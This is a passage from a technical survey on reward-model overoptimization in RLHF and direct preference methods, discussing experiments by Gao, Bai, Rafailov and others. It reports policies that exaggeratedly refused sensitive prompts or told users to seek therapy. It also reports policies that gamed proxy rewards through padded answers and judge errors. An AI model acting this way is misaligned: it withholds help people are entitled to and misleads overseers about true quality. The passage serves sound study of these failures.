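The experiments used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy was trained against a 52-billion-parameter train PM, and in the other, each policy was trained against a train PM of its own size. Test PMs of all seven sizes then scored every policy, which gave 49 comparisons per set.

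The two reward models always agreed closely early in training and diverged later. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test reward model. The researchers conclude that larger reward models are more robust and that robustness gradually declines at higher scores. Some of the difference between sizes may have another cause. Models with 52 billion parameters wrote nearly all the training data, so responses from much smaller policies would have been unfamiliar to every reward model. Some runs with those smaller policies were also unstable.

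If each reward model only added independent noise of constant size, the test PM's gain should be a fixed fraction of the train PM's gain from the first step. Close agreement followed by divergence instead suggests that training first improved features that both models scored similarly, then features that only the train PM overrated. But a proportional gap would also be small at first and might be hard to see on a plot.

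Bai and colleagues describe the train PM as "more easily exploited at higher rewards," but each of these rewards is an average over a policy's outputs, not the score of a single output.

The same paper also checks the reward model's predictions against human judgments. Crowdworkers held conversations with snapshots of a policy from different stages of training and chose between the snapshots' replies. The researchers converted these choices to Elo scores, which showed that the policy improved much less than the reward model predicted.

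However, much of the discrepancy arose because the two measurements used different conversations. For the prediction, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, while in the human test the snapshots wrote every reply. When the researchers applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' own conversations, its predictions were much closer to the human results. A gap between predicted and human scores can therefore overstate the reward model's errors if the two measurements use different prompts.

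### Harmlessness scores and affected prompts

An earlier stage of the same project gives the clearest early example of a gap that depends on prompt type. Bai and colleagues tracked a 52-billion-parameter policy's average reward separately on requests for help and on prompts people had written to provoke harmful replies. They compared these averages with the scores of responses in the reward model's comparison data.

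The policy's average score stayed well within the range of the comparison data on requests for help, but on the provocative prompts it moved into the upper tail, where the reward model had few training examples. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimized for harmlessness while probably still underoptimizing for helpfulness.

The policies' behavior fits this explanation. Many of them gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. A policy can score well on provocative prompts by learning to recognize and refuse them, which is easier than learning to be helpful. The reward model's training data also contained few thoughtful answers to harmful requests, because crowdworkers had chosen the more harmful of two responses at each turn, which made conversations more harmful as they went on.

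This looks like the pattern of affected prompts, with most outputs to those prompts overrated. But the researchers plotted only the reward model's scores and judged the usefulness of the replies by reading them, so they didn't measure the proxy–gold gap. The upper tail here is also a range of scores in the training data, and the policy's average moved into it. The plot doesn't compare the policy's own top-scoring outputs with its other outputs.

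The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help. Limiting the whole policy's KL divergence would have been less targeted, because it would also have restricted improvement in helpfulness, which still had room to improve.

### What fresh reward models should gain

Gao and colleagues used their law to predict how much a developer gains from the remedy described earlier, retraining the proxy on fresh preferences as the policy improves. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds. Each round covers $d/k$ and adds

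$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

to gold reward. Adding up the $k$ rounds gives

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k),$$

which exceeds the result of a single round by $\beta\, d \log k$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a single round reaches its peak of 1.8 at $d = 4.5$. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add about 2.5, for a total of 4.3.

The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. This may be optimistic, because Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate on responses from better policies. The formula also assumes that the distances from each round add up, as they would if training always moved the policy in the same direction. If each round moved it at right angles to all earlier rounds, four equal rounds would take it only twice as far as one.

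The predicted gain also grows without limit as the rounds get shorter, which can't be right. The researchers expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance per round but didn't measure that distance. Under their interpretation of $\alpha$, new reward models wouldn't reduce regressional Goodhart, since the extra term involves only $\beta$.

In 2025, Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds of proxy training and PPO, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, they collected new responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy, and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. The most reliable method trained each proxy on the data from all rounds so far and reset the policy to the reference policy each round. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round and gold reward improved,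 but gains were small after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Restarting the policy keeps distances from accumulating, so this procedure differs from the one in the 2022 formula. A variant that continued from the previous policy is closer to that procedure, but it did far worse. The policy overoptimized in the first two rounds and never recovered, with an average gold reward of zero or below in the third and fourth. Starting each round from a blend of the previous policy and that policy's starting point led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

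The formula assumes many short rounds, and each round in this experiment ran well past the peak, so these results don't refute it. But they show that new reward models may not repair a policy that has already overoptimized. A developer who wants to keep training the same policy therefore has to stop each round early.

The researchers argue that mean scores don't capture differences among high rewards, so they also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores for each policy's outputs. They used maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The discrepancy first fell as training progressed, then rose again at high KL divergence in every round, most rapidly in the first.

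This shows that the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged, but not where the errors are, because the measure compares the two sets of scores without matching them output by output. If a proxy scored three responses 1, 2 and 3 while the gold model scored them 3, 2 and 1, the discrepancy would be zero even though the proxy ranked them backwards. The researchers had both scores for each output, so they could have plotted the gap against proxy reward instead.

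### Gold scores for individual outputs

Recent experiments with rubric rewards come closer to showing which outputs have the gap, because a second judge can grade the same response on the same criteria. *Rubric Dropout* does this every 20 training steps with a stronger judge from a different model family, and records both the average gap and the fraction of criteria that the proxy judge marks as satisfied but the stronger judge rejects. A fixed bias in the proxy judge would only raise the proxy curve by a constant, so gold reward can fall while proxy reward rises only if the policy's outputs change.

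Mahmoud and colleagues report these disagreements in much more detail. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

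With the weak judge, training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward improved much less and then leveled off. Every 25 iterations, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the judge since the last check that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. HealthBench scores peaked partway through the weak-judge medical run and then lost a quarter of their gain.

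The rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes per response, because fewer real improvements may remain to be found. Suppose 100 newly credited criteria include 60 real improvements and 40 mistakes. If a later period has only 20 real improvements and another 40 mistakes, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. The widening difference between the judge's reward and the panel's is better evidence that errors accumulated.

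Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of them, the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a match that was too loose. These shares hardly changed during training or between judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. This looks more like an increase in common errors than the discovery of a rare trick with a very high reward. But the counts combine all responses, so they don't show how many responses contained the errors.

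Another test in the paper gives stronger evidence of broad overrating. It compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. If both figures refer to the same responses, the two verdicts conflict on at least 64% of prompts, since $85.8 + 78.4 - 100 = 64.2$.

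An error confined to one output or one prompt in ten couldn't produce that much conflict. The rubrics must have overrated the trained policy's responses, relative to the original model's, on most prompts. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. These ratings suggest that the policy gained reward by writing longer answers with more claims. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, so longer answers could satisfy more of them on almost any prompt.

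The padded-answer example at the start of this section works the same way. The longer answers would probably all score highly compared with the original model's usual answers. The result is therefore compatible with Zhang and colleagues' claim that errors at high rewards drive overoptimization, even though the errors seem to affect most of the trained policy's outputs.

These results call for caution because the judges were all language models, which may dislike long answers more than patients or doctors would, and because the researchers trained only one policy per setting. A preference also shows which response is better but not by how much, so the gap could still be considerably larger on some outputs than on others.

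*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a measure designed to address the separate question of whether a trained policy's top-scoring outputs are worse than the rest. A large vision-language model labels each of the policy's outputs as reward hacking or not. The paper then calculates the share of hacked outputs among all outputs and among only those that the training reward scores above the response of the supervised policy, the model before reinforcement learning. A higher share in the second group would mean that the reward favors hacked outputs.

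This comparison loses its power once training has raised the reward. Suppose 20% of outputs are hacked and the training reward scores 95% of all outputs above the supervised policy's. Between 16% and 21% of those higher-scoring outputs must then be hacked, even if every hacked output has one of the highest scores. Comparing the top tenth of outputs for each prompt with the other nine tenths would avoid this problem. If the experimenter drew enough outputs per prompt, it would need no labels beyond those the judge already provides.

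## Direct preference methods: overoptimization without a separate reward model

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both optimize a proxy that stays fixed while the experimenter measures gold reward. Direct preference methods have no such proxy because they train the policy directly on preference pairs. Their policies can still get worse as training moves them away from the reference policy. To find which responses account for the decline, the experimenter needs a score to compare with gold reward, which can be computed from the policy's own probabilities.

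### The reward model inside the policy

DPO relies on the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, the policy $\pi_r$ that gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If we substitute the earlier expression for $r$ in terms of this policy, the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy. In their 2023 paper on DPO, Rafailov and colleagues use this result in reverse to show that any trained policy is the exact solution for its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, plus any term that depends only on the prompt. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every reward function, up to differences that don't affect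 Bradley–Terry preferences, so in principle a developer loses nothing by leaving out the separate reward model.

The implicit reward, which serves as the proxy, averages $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy over the trained policy's own outputs, and zero or less over the reference policy's outputs. The trained policy's average proxy reward therefore rises whenever it moves away from the reference policy in any direction, even if the preference labels were random. For direct preference methods, overoptimization means that gold reward falls while KL divergence grows.

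### What counts as a high score

The responses with the highest implicit reward are those whose probability has risen by the largest factor relative to the reference policy, which need not be the responses the policy produces most often. Suppose training raises one response from 10% to 20% and another from one in a million to one in a thousand. With $\beta = 0.1$, their implicit rewards are 0.07 and 0.69, even though the trained policy produces the first 200 times as often.

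Responses with high implicit rewards are also necessarily rare in samples from the reference policy. A response with an implicit reward of at least $s$ is at least $e^{s/\beta}$ times more likely under the trained policy than under the reference policy. Since the trained policy's probabilities can't add up to more than 1, such responses make up at most a fraction $e^{-s/\beta}$ of the reference policy's output. For $\beta = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, that is at most about one response in 22,000. A pool of 1,000 reference responses per prompt would usually contain none of them, though it would be enough to study the top 1% for an ordinary proxy. Experimenters therefore have to sample from the trained policy to study high implicit rewards.

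### Win rates for DPO, IPO and SLiC

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, ran the main experiment on overoptimization in direct preference methods, comparing three losses. Each loss depends only on the lead $m$, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Effect of further training when the lead exceeds 1 |
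|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | Widens the lead, with less and less force |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | None |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | Brings the lead back towards 1 |

If each pair has only one label, the DPO loss keeps falling however large the lead gets, so the lead stops growing only when training ends or pairs interfere with each other. The IPO paper argues that DPO therefore fails to enforce its KL penalty, and it introduces the squared loss to fix this.

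The researchers used Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts. They trained each model with each loss at seven values of $\beta$, for one pass through 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, and the win rate took the place of gold reward. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between policies may be noise.

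For all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With a weak penalty, win rate peaked after about a quarter of the data and then fell while KL divergence kept growing. That is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still rising to its full value for the first 150. The researchers evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak could have come somewhat earlier or later. DPO and SLiC produced similar trends with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

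For the same $\beta$, IPO generally ended at a lower KL divergence than the other two losses and overoptimized less. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference policy, and its performance began to decline almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or none.

This size effect may come from the larger reward model rather than the larger policy, since one network serves as both in direct preference methods. That would be consistent with Gao and colleagues' results, in which larger proxies were more robust but larger policies exploited a fixed proxy about as much as smaller ones. The 2024 experiment can't separate the effect of policy size from that of reward model size.

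Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the formula from the reinforcement-learning experiments, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, where $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the KL penalty. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which is the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The win rates therefore rise and then fall, but we can't tell from them which of the two laws they follow.

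The curves also differ from those of Gao and colleagues, who follow a policy as it optimizes one fixed proxy. Here each point has its own implicit reward, because the policy and its reward model change together, both during a run and across values of $\beta$. A decline could mean that the policy has optimized its reward too hard or that further training has made the implicit reward worse. These may be the same event, since the policy is always the exact solution for its current implicit reward.

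### Length explains part of the implicit reward

Preference data often favour longer responses, and DPO can amplify this bias. Adding a length correction to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse. These policies therefore exploit other features besides length.

They also measured how closely implicit reward follows length. They drew summaries from each policy for held-out posts, fitted

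$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \text{error},$$

where $|y|$ is the summary's length, and recorded $R^2$, the share of variation that length explains. It was higher for smaller models and for policies that had stayed closer to the reference policy. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity, or a limited KL budget, relies more on simple features such as length.

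Part of this relationship would exist even if training had no preference for length. The log ratio is a sum over tokens, and for text sampled from the policy each token adds a positive amount on average. If each token added 0.1 nats, a 30-token summary would score 3 nats and a 60-token summary 6. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the existence of a correlation.

This regression is the only part of the experiment that uses implicit rewards for individual outputs, and it compares them with length rather than quality. The win rates measure whole policies. The researchers never ranked a policy's outputs by implicit reward and checked whether GPT-4 rejected the highest-scoring outputs more often, so their results can't show whether the gap between implicit reward and GPT-4's judgments depends on the score. Such a test would need several outputs per prompt, because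 implicit rewards omit the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which varies by prompt, and so can't be compared between prompts.

### Why ranking accuracy hardly predicted win rate

The implicit reward can also classify preference pairs, and it is correct when it scores the preferred response higher. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between this accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and the correlation disappeared within each model size. Training loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did.

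For separate reward models, by contrast, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted the results of optimization considerably better. The comparison is not quite fair, because they deliberately varied the quality of the labels, while the direct preference methods all used the same data. A narrower range of accuracies would weaken any correlation. The correlation is also likely to be weak because accuracy depends on the order of two existing responses, while win rate depends on what the policy writes, which may resemble neither of them.

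The researchers propose a more detailed explanation that treats writing as a series of choices, one token at a time. In this view, a partial response has a value that depends on every token that could follow it, including tokens that never follow it in the data. If $v(t)$ is the estimated value of continuing with token $t$, the value of the partial response is

$$\beta\log\sum_t \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)\, e^{v(t)/\beta}.$$

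Suppose the reference policy gives 99% probability to a token with a value of 0 and 1% to an untested token that the model wrongly values at 1. With $\beta = 1$, the partial response has a value of 0.02, so the error hardly matters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value is 0.54. A weak KL penalty thus lets an error about an unseen continuation inflate the value of the text before it. The policy could rank every pair in the data correctly and still favor text that leads to that continuation. This account fits the results, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

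Implicit rewards also generalize less well than separate reward models on new responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that they consistently did worse in tests with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call this puzzling, because both kinds can use the same training data, loss and language model. The only difference is that a separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the text, while an implicit one uses token probabilities. Their theory and experiments indicate that implicit reward models rely more on superficial token-level cues, so a paraphrase of a good answer could lose much of its score.

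*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, includes a best-of-n test in which the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO was 31% accurate, compared with 49% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model based on Qwen3. These two models differ in training data as well as in how they compute rewards, so the controlled comparison by Razin and colleagues is better evidence about the cause of the gap.

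### Probability on responses outside the data

Preference pairs leave most of a policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain only two contradictory labels: one person preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, and another preferred $y_2$ to $y_1$. If $m$ is now the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$, the total DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m).$$

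The loss is smallest at $m = 0$. If the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, any other policy that does the same reaches this minimum. Two examples are $(0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0)$ and $(\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon,\, 1-2\varepsilon)$ for any small positive $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the second policy generates $y_3$ 99.8% of the time, although $y_3$ was never compared with anything. Both policies have a loss of $2\log 2$, about 1.39. Rafailov and colleagues use $(0, 0, 1)$ as their second policy, but that makes the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ infinite, so a small positive $\varepsilon$ is safer.

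IPO has the same problem, since its total loss of $2m^2 + 2$ is also smallest at $m = 0$. SLiC's total loss is 2 for every $m$ between −1 and 1, so it doesn't even single out one value of $m$.

The example uses contradictory labels for simplicity, but the weakness is more general. Dividing the probabilities of both responses in a pair by 100 preserves their ratio and shifts the lost probability to other responses. The researchers prove that, for finite datasets under certain conditions, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while giving probability to responses outside the data.

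A separate reward model is also not trained directly on unseen responses. But in reinforcement learning, the policy must generate a response before a high score can raise that response's probability, and the KL penalty then applies to it. A direct method can raise the probability of an unseen response without sampling or scoring it.

The loss permits the outcome in the three-response example, but training from the reference policy would not produce it. The two opposite labels cancel out, so the policy would not change. With a single label and a separate logit for each response, as in the simple model of Shang and colleagues, training would raise the preferred response's probability. Both compared responses can lose probability only if updates to one response's logit also change the logits of others, as they do in a neural network.

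Rafailov and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with a small recurrent neural network that chose one of three options at each of three steps, so it could produce 27 sequences. They first trained it to imitate three of these sequences, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC using a single preference between two of those three. They repeated this with $\beta$ set to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

A large share of the probability generally moved to sequences outside the data, mostly to a few of them. The two compared sequences, including the preferred one, often lost much of their probability. Results for DPO varied widely between repeated runs, and in some runs the preferred sequence kept a substantial share. One would expect this variation if many different policies have nearly the same loss.

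The experiment deliberately exaggerates the shortage of data. It shows that probability can end up on unseen sequences, but because it has no gold reward, it doesn't show that these sequences are bad. Language models also learn a lot about sensible text before preference training, which may make some unseen responses much better than others.

Preferred responses can lose probability in language models too. Rafailov and colleagues found that as this loss grew, win rate rose at first and fell only later, much as it did with increasing KL divergence. Some loss is expected because the reference model has usually learned from the preferred responses, and moving away from it tends to make them less likely. Better responses may take their place.

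An error on an unseen response is hard to place in a ranking of the reference policy's samples. In the example above, if the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability, $y_3$ becomes about three times as likely and so gets the highest implicit reward, whatever its quality. A separate reward model might rank $y_3$ anywhere, and if the reference policy almost never generated $y_3$, it wouldn't appear in the ranking.

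### Later experiments and remedies

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, repeated the Reddit experiment with a real gold model, which labelled the training pairs for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and later judged the trained policies. With a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), DPO and most of the remedies they compared reached their best win rate after training on 30–40% of the data and then declined. This agrees well with the earlier result, which was measured with a different kind of judge.

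They trace the decline to the KL penalty. Let $\rho$ be the difference between the two log ratios in a pair, so that $m = \beta\rho$. Near the reference policy, a direct preference loss is approximately

$$g(0) + g'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] + \tfrac{1}{2}g''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2],$$

where $g$ is the loss as a function of the lead. The middle term widens the lead, and the last one restrains the policy. If the pairs came from the current policy, the last term would have the same gradient as the KL divergence, apart from a constant factor. But the pairs come from a fixed dataset. Once the policy has moved away, the restraint still applies to the old responses and no longer to the ones the policy now writes.

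Their remedy, importance sampling, multiplies each pair's loss by

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

with a cap to prevent extreme values. Pairs that the current policy might still write count for more. With the weak penalty, the policy settled at a $d$ of about 5.5, or 30 nats, and its win rate didn't decline. The method works partly by stopping early. If both responses in a pair fall to a tenth of their original probability, the pair's weight falls to 0.01, and training on it almost ceases. It therefore limits how far the policy moves without correcting what the implicit reward gets wrong.

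Nguyen and colleagues also trained policies on Anthropic's dialogue data and had two judges compare the responses with the preferred ones in the dataset.

| Method | Win rate, reward model as judge | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| DPO with an added imitation loss | 81.5% | 66.5% |
| DPO with a length correction | 83.9% | 58.0% |
| χPO (a stronger penalty than KL alone) | 81.3% | 67.2% |
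| Importance-sampled DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% |

The reward model ranked the length-corrected policy second, while GPT-4 ranked it last. GPT-4 may favour longer answers, or the reward model may have overrated the shorter ones. Either way, whether a policy appears overoptimized can depend on which judge supplies the gold reward.

A single $\beta$ for all pairs may also waste KL divergence. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts $\beta$ for each pair during training. The method estimates how slightly raising or lowering $\beta$ would change the policy's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one. If either change would separate the two more clearly, the method makes that change for that pair. The estimate reuses probabilities that DPO already computes, so it needs no extra runs of the model.

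With Gemma 2 2B on the same dialogue data, Lee and colleagues' method reached a higher best win rate than DPO and needed less KL divergence than a rival method that periodically replaces the reference policy. Each curve has only four values of $\beta$, and the judge was PairRM, a learned model that compares responses, so this is weaker evidence about gold reward than the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. Lee and colleagues also read individual preference pairs and found that the difference in implicit reward didn't always match the difference in quality. They checked single responses this way only in selected examples from the dataset, not among a policy's own highest-scoring responses.

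The rise and fall also appears in larger and more recent models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. Under DPO, win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the lowest loss on held-out pairs didn't select the best checkpoint, as one would expect if the loss is only weakly related to what the policy writes.

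Their theory treats unseen responses as a coverage problem. It uses the same measure, $C$, as Huang and colleagues' bound for best-of-n, but compares the target policy with the distribution that produced the dataset rather than the reference policy. A low $C$ means the data contain many of the responses the target policy would write. Guarantees for DPO depend on the highest $C$ over all possible policies. If some response has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the data, a policy that always writes it has a $C$ of a million, so the guarantee is very weak even when the data cover good responses well.

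Barla and colleagues remove this dependence by splitting the data and training a policy on each part. They base each response's probability on the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns it, after a correction for each prompt, so a response that only one policy has raised by accident stays unlikely. With two or three policies, win rates rose and then levelled off instead of falling. At their best epochs, the combined policies beat the initial model in 76% of comparisons for Llama and 87% for Mistral, against 71% and 83% for χPO.

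Taking the lowest probability across policies wouldn't have removed mistakes that every policy made, so the improvement suggests that some of the damage comes from accidental errors that differ between training runs. Part of the improvement could have a simpler cause. Each policy sees only a half or a third of the data and so makes fewer updates per epoch, which might merely delay the decline. The formal guarantee doesn't settle this, because it covers only finite lists of prompts and responses and requires an amount of data that grows with the square of the number of possible responses, far more than anyone could collect for ordinary text.
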